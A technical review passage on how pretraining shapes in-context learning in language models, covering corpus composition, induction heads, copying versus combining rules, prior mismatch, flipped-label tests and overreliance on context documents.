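If particular patterns matter, some kinds of writing should be better training data than others. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on different parts of its corpus. Models with less text trained on it more times, so nearly every model processed 150 billion tokens in total. The table gives few-shot scores out of 100. Always giving the most common answer would score 50 on film reviews, 0 on reading comprehension and 8 on news topics.

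| Training text | Distinct tokens | Film reviews | Reading comprehension | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of all sources | 6 billion | 74.7 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| Blogs | 27 billion | 80.3 | 10.9 | 48.2 |
| Comment threads | 27 billion | 80.5 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| Online communities | 27 billion | 49.9 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| News | 27 billion | 50.6 | 0.8 | 27.2 |
| Questions and answers | 27 billion | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
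| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Questions and answers plus encyclopedias | 28.7 billion | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |

With the same amount of text, pre-training on blogs and comment threads led to far better results on film reviews than pre-training on news or community posts. Two sources that were almost no help on their own for reading comprehension worked well together, but combining community posts and news still gave weak results, even at 150 billion tokens. Doubling the blog text to 54 billion tokens raised the reading comprehension score from 10.9 to 49.1.

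General skill at predicting text does not explain the differences. Among the models trained on a single source, the one trained on the full set of community posts had the second-lowest perplexity across all the sources but was among the worst few-shot learners. Knowledge of the subject does not explain the differences either. A model trained on 73 billion tokens of news had evidently learned something about news topics, since it scored 48.0 on them without demonstrations, but its score fell to 14.4 with 70 demonstrations. Shin and colleagues did not identify what blogs have that news lacks, and they seem to have trained only one model on each corpus, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

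### Induction heads

The accounts so far concern the training data. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a mechanism that such data might produce inside the network. Induction heads repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

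Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted to that point too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, and they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

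*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

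Fittschen and colleagues traced most of the head start from pre-training in next-word prediction to induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. A network that already has induction heads avoids this delay.

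An exact induction head can only copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Olsson and colleagues suspected that looser versions, like the nearest-neighbour heads in GPT-2, do most of the in-context learning in large models. But these still need a useful earlier example in the prompt, and many tasks require an answer that appears nowhere in it.

### Copying an example or combining rules

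*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which copying and combining lead to different answers. Each prompt adds endings to made-up words. For example, it might show that "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It also gives three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". Combining the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model can't answer from memory.

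The main measure is the copied answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to these two answers. Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% and eight gave it at most 30%. Model size did not determine this share. Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80%, while Qwen3-1.7B, with a seventh as many parameters, gave it 9%.

Yang and colleagues also measured which part of the prompt controlled the answer. They blocked the model's attention to one piece of the prompt at a time and recorded how far this moved the balance between the two answers. If blocking "-um" in the closest example has more effect than blocking "many" in the question, the example controls the answer. They repeated this at many points in the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

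| Text seen by OLMo-2-7B | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 11 billion tokens | Starts its answer with the right made-up word |
| 76 billion | Applies the rule for the first property on its own |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations that the prompt already shows |
| 338 billion | Applies the rule for the second property on its own |
| 336–630 billion | The question takes over control from the closest example |
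| About 1.5 trillion | Picks the missing combination from four options more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | Writes the missing combination without options in 15% of prompts |

The model therefore had all the parts of the task long before it could combine them. Accuracy alone would have shown no progress for more than a trillion tokens, although the model had already changed how it used the prompt. Even the finished model wrote the right form in only 30% of prompts.

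These timings depend heavily on the format. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with arbitrary codes, OLMo-2-7B passed chance at 143 billion tokens, about a tenth of what it needed with the original endings and at roughly the same time as control shifted. So the order in the table may not hold for other tasks.

They also followed other models with public checkpoints, making 17 training runs in all. Accuracy ended above chance in seven, and in none of these did it rise before the first sign of a shift in control, although in one run control wavered for more than a trillion tokens. None of the other ten made a lasting shift. More text alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. Training of the Pythia models ended at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2-7B shifted, but OLMoE, another Ai2 model, was trained on 5 trillion and never shifted.

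### Teaching the missing skill

Yang and colleagues then tried to produce the shift deliberately. They took SmolLM2-1.7B after 2.1 trillion tokens, when it still gave 82% to the copy, and trained it on another billion. In one version, 3% of the new text was artificial documents that defined some endings and then combined them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them artificial, the copy's share was near zero and the model wrote the missing form in 56% of prompts, rising to 99% by the end. With ordinary text alone, the model wrote the missing form in 1% of prompts, and passages from real documents that define a term and later use it did not improve on that.

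Removing the tendency to copy did not help. In a smaller SmolLM2, Yang and colleagues penalised the attention heads that most favoured the copied answer until those heads almost ignored the closest example. The model still never wrote the right form. Combining the rules was evidently a separate skill that the model had not yet learned, rather than one masked by copying.

Models can learn that skill quickly when trained directly on the task. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, one of the copying models, on prompts that asked for the missing combination. After 50 steps of 32 prompts each, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Pre-training may well have made this learning fast by teaching the component skills, but the experiment did not include a matched model trained from random weights.

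### One prior or several?

Formally, a language model has a single prior, because it assigns one probability distribution over all possible sequences of text. But calling that prior better or worse for in-context learning in general is misleading, because a change in training can improve some in-context skills and worsen others.

When Yang and colleagues trained small adapters for OLMo-2-7B on their artificial documents, the share of missing forms the model wrote rose from 29% to more than 90%, but its accuracy on SCAN, with demonstrations in the prompt, fell by 17 to 22 points. Another set of exercises, in which the model has to use a label defined in the prompt, raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a question-sorting dataset but did not change its performance on the word endings.

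The models that combined endings also tended to combine arbitrary codes and Southern Quechua suffixes, so some of the ability carries over from one notation to another. But how much a model gains from pre-training depends on its training data, how far its training has progressed and what the prompt requires.

This matters for Han and Padó's conclusion about GPT-2 because SCAN and COGS test whether a model can combine known parts. That skill came late in OLMo-2-7B and never appeared in Pythia. Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-2, but all five Pythia models they tested tended to copy, and even the smallest has more than three times as many parameters as Han and Padó's GPT-2. If GPT-2 is similar, it probably learned to find and copy relevant examples in pre-training but had to learn the rules for combining them in meta-training.

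## When does a pre-trained prior fail to help, or do harm?

A prior helps when the task in the prompt resembles the tasks it favours. In the halving calculation at the start, a learner with a badly matched prior needed ten more demonstrations than a neutral one, but it still learned the task. A real network may not learn it, because it doesn't weigh evidence as an ideal Bayesian learner would, and because initial weights that suit one set of tasks can hinder training on another.

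### When a random start overtakes

The clearest case is the crossover in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, where a GPT-2-style network pre-trained on linear tasks lost its lead over a randomly initialised one as the amount of new data grew. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on examples of the task it is about to answer. Each task was a linear function with 60 coefficients, and each prompt held 40 demonstrations. The last 25 coefficients tended to be large and the first 25 small in the pre-training tasks, and the reverse was true in the new tasks.

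The researchers then trained both networks on between 64 and 512 further examples of a new task, and the random network began to outperform the other within that range.

They explain the crossover with a one-layer model that is simple enough to solve. Its prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = xᵀ W Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The sum over the n demonstrations gives a noisy, scaled-up estimate of the function's d coefficients. The model learns only the matrix W, which turns this into a usable estimate. If the pre-training tasks favoured no direction, the best W shrinks the estimate equally in every direction. This works for any linear function but leaves a lot of noise in the estimate. For one fixed function, a better W memorises the function and always returns roughly its coefficients.

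One gradient step from W = 0 leads almost straight to the memorised solution, given enough examples. The same step from the pre-trained W adds the memorised function to the general method, which is still there with its noise. Let α be n/d, and let γ be k/d, where k is the number of new training examples. Taking the error from always answering zero as 1, the errors for large problems are approximately

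random start: 1/(1 + γ)

pre-trained start: 1/(1 + α) − [γ/(1 + γ)] / (1 + α)³

The two are equal when γ = (1 + α)²/(2 + α). The table applies these formulas to 400 coefficients and 200 demonstrations.

| New training examples | Error, pre-trained start | Error, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 360 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 0 |

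This example has no mismatch, since pre-training covered all directions equally. A network trained for many tasks can fall behind simply because the new data concern only one task.

Pre-training does harm when the new task depends on a single direction that the pre-training tasks never used. The random start then does better than the pre-trained one, however few examples there are. Even before the extra training, the pre-trained model does worse than always answering zero, because it adds only noise. In one such case, with 500 coefficients and 250 demonstrations, its error is about 1.22 by the formula. If the pre-training tasks used only the direction that matters, the pre-trained start always does better.

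The theory allows only one gradient step, which limits how far the pre-trained model can move from its old solution, although further steps brought much smaller gains in the researchers' tests. More importantly, the random start in the one-layer model does better by memorising one function, so it would be useless on the next. The result shows that pre-training can make it harder to fit one task with plenty of data, but it is weaker evidence that pre-training can damage the ability to learn new tasks from demonstrations.

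### Measuring the mismatch

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when the weights stay fixed after pre-training. They trained a similar one-layer model on linear tasks from one distribution and tested it on tasks from another. Part of the resulting error depends on how well the two distributions line up:

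e_misalign = (1/d) tr(C_test K)

Here "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and C_test describes how much the new tasks vary in each direction. K comes from pre-training and is large in directions where the pre-training tasks varied little. When the two matrices share the same main directions, the formula multiplies how much the new tasks vary in each direction by how poorly pre-training prepared the model for that direction, then averages the products.

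Replacing K with the inverse of the pre-training variances gives a simpler version of the measure. If the pre-training variances in two directions are 1.8 and 0.2, new tasks with the same variances have a misalignment of 1. Swapping the new tasks' variances raises it to about 4.6, while putting all their variance in the first direction lowers it to 0.56. The best test tasks for this model are therefore not the ones it trained on. Letey and colleagues proved that this also holds for their full measure, given enough pre-training sequences.

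The full K also accounts for noise, short prompts and a limited number of pre-training tasks. Its main prediction is that error rises with misalignment. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, K had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across test distributions. The simple inverse reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from matching directions. The tasks had only 20 coefficients, and the test used a single pre-training distribution.

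The analysis also predicts that more varied pre-training can hurt. Adding distinct tasks lowers the error when the test tasks are well aligned with the pre-training tasks, but can raise it when the test tasks depend on directions underrepresented in pre-training. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, pre-training on more functions helped the network with new ones, but the new functions came from the same distribution.

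A model can sometimes do better when its pre-training distribution differs from the test distribution. When there are few distinct tasks, the model can do better if pre-training concentrates more heavily on the main directions than the test does, because it then learns a few directions well instead of many badly. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration leaves the model unprepared for the other directions.

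### Which functions do language models expect?

Nobody can calculate this misalignment for a language model, because the distribution of tasks in its training text is unknown. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to infer a model's prior from its predictions. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 input-output pairs as text, and asked for the next output. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how smooth its functions are.

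For each prompt, they calculated what an ideal learner would predict under several kernels and how probable each prediction made the model's answer. The kernel that makes the answers most probable should describe the model's prior.

On functions of one variable, Qwen3's answers best fitted the roughest kernel, whose functions are jagged at every scale. Llama and Gemma models gave the same result. On functions of three or four variables, Qwen3's answers best fitted the smoothest kernel.

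The one-variable result is doubtful because the method is biased towards rough kernels. A rough kernel makes predictions with a wide spread, so errors count less against it. An answer 0.3 away from the prediction is one standard deviation out when the standard deviation is 0.3, but six when it is 0.05. Akata and colleagues checked for this bias by replacing the language model with an ideal learner that had a prior for smooth functions, and the method still selected the rough kernel. When they corrected for the bias by adding the same extra spread to every prediction, smoother kernels often fitted the language models better. The models' preference for functions that change over short distances remained after the correction.

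The error rates are easier to interpret. Qwen3 did much better than a baseline that copies the output of the nearest earlier input, and it often came close to the ideal learner. Llama-3.1-8B could not beat this baseline, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so only occasionally. Pre-training on text therefore doesn't guarantee a useful prior for numerical functions, but further training can supply one. After Akata and colleagues trained small adapters on smooth functions, Qwen3-8B's errors on new functions moved closer to the ideal learner's.

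### Recognising a task or learning it

With tasks in words, researchers can create a mismatch without knowing the whole prior, by changing what the labels mean. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways for a model to use demonstrations. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task and then relies on what it learned in pre-training. Which label goes with which input makes no difference, so

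p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

where the right-hand side treats the inputs and labels as two separate lists. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the pairs themselves.

To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition they assigned the labels at random, so only recognition could help. In another they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and removed any description of the task, so the model had to learn from the example pairs.

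With random labels, scores were about the same at every model size and prompt length. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With numbers as labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their scores with ordinary labels, though LLaMA-65B did not.

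On this evidence, even a small pre-trained model can recognise a familiar task, but this doesn't help when the labels are meaningless. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the ability to recognise a familiar task competes during pre-training with the ability to learn a new one from examples, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

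The boundary between recognizing a task and learning one is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A model that learns to write 0 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones still has to know what a negative review is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the new labels back to familiar concepts, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

### Labels that mean the opposite

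Demonstrations with flipped labels conflict with the prior. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 32 demonstrations of two-label tasks and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, and PaLM fell to as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance.

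Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it never scored below chance with flipped labels. Text-davinci-002 did, although it was also instruction-tuned.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a remedy similar to label shuffling. Symbol tuning trains a model on demonstrations whose labels are arbitrary symbols. It restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training included no flipped labels.

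These models are now several generations old. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, 8 correct | Accuracy, 8 flipped | Answers matching the flipped rule |
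|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Long film reviews | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| News topics | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

On film reviews, the model's answers split almost evenly between the labels' ordinary meaning and the flipped one. Krishna Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model.

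One flipped demonstration lowered the model's accuracy on the film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. These figures suggest that eight demonstrations did not resolve the conflict between the model's prior and the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues used four times as many, so a longer prompt might have resolved it.

On duplicate-question detection, demonstrations with flipped labels raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. Although the labels followed the wrong rule, the demonstrations apparently helped the model recognise the task, and this helped accuracy more than the wrong labels hurt it.

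Small models can also follow the prompt too readily. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in which every demonstration had the same label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, even when the label was an ordinary one for the task. When the demonstrations used a variety of nonsense words as labels, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. Liu proposes that a model treats whatever appears in the label position as the complete list of possible answers. Models of this size can therefore drop their usual answers without learning a new rule. This fits Yang and colleagues' results with made-up word endings, where many models could copy an ending but not combine the rules.

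*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) provides evidence from images on larger recent models, with up to 235 billion parameters. The prompts contain up to 32 demonstrations, some of them counterfactual. The researchers balanced the labels wherever they could, which guards against the effect Liu found.

### Trusting the context too much

A model can also rely on its prompt when it should rely on what it learned in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) argues that training encourages this whenever the context contains the information needed for the answer, because the model can then lower its loss by using the context, without storing that information in its weights.

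The experiments used tiny transformers with at most 7.5 million parameters, trained from scratch with different numbers of demonstrations. In one task, the network applied a named operation, such as NOT, to a string of zeros and ones. It could learn during training what NOT does, or work out the rule from each prompt. At test time, some prompts contained demonstrations of a wrong rule, such as one where the NOT operation left every digit unchanged.

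Networks trained with more demonstrations depended on them more, and their performance approached chance when the demonstrations were wrong. The same pattern appeared with operations on strings of letters, where it was stronger in larger networks, but not in digit-by-digit arithmetic. A cipher task showed only a small change at the longest prompts.

Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that the habit forms when the demonstrations offer an easier solution than storing the rule. They used the average size of the gradients during training as a rough measure of difficulty. It fell with more demonstrations in the two affected tasks but did not fall significantly in the other two. A correlation across four tasks is only weak support for the explanation.

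Following demonstrations that contradict what a model learned earlier counts as success in a flipped-label test but as an error here, because the prompts have different purposes. A network trained with label shuffling, like some of Han and Padó's, has learned nothing that would lead it to discount a prompt.

Pre-trained models can acquire the same habit. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology, placing eight one-sentence documents before each question. Either none, four or all eight of the training documents for each question were relevant, and the relevant ones always supported the right answer. The table gives percent accuracy on new questions after training with only irrelevant or only relevant documents. Training with four of each mostly gave results in between.

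| Model | Documents in training | Test without documents | Test with supporting documents | Test with misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Irrelevant | 28.6 | 47.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Relevant | 23.2 | 73.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Irrelevant | 64.7 | 86.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Relevant | 58.4 | 89.8 | 28.5 |

Training with relevant documents made both models better at using good evidence, worse when they had no evidence, and easier to mislead. The larger model gained 3.5 points from supporting documents but lost 14.5 with misleading ones.

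The models had in effect learned a prior that the context is reliable, which was true throughout their training. Mixing in some misleading documents during training might have taught them to check the context against their own knowledge, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also varied documents, not demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

A third experiment tested for the same trade-off in pre-training. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the context window. Scores on language understanding and question answering peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then declined as the window grew to 32,768. For the two smallest models, they also filled the longer windows with unrelated 512-token passages. Prediction of ordinary text then neither improved nor got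 worse with length, so the useful information in long documents must cause both the improvement and the decline. The test questions included no demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether models with longer windows became better at learning from a prompt in exchange for their lower scores.
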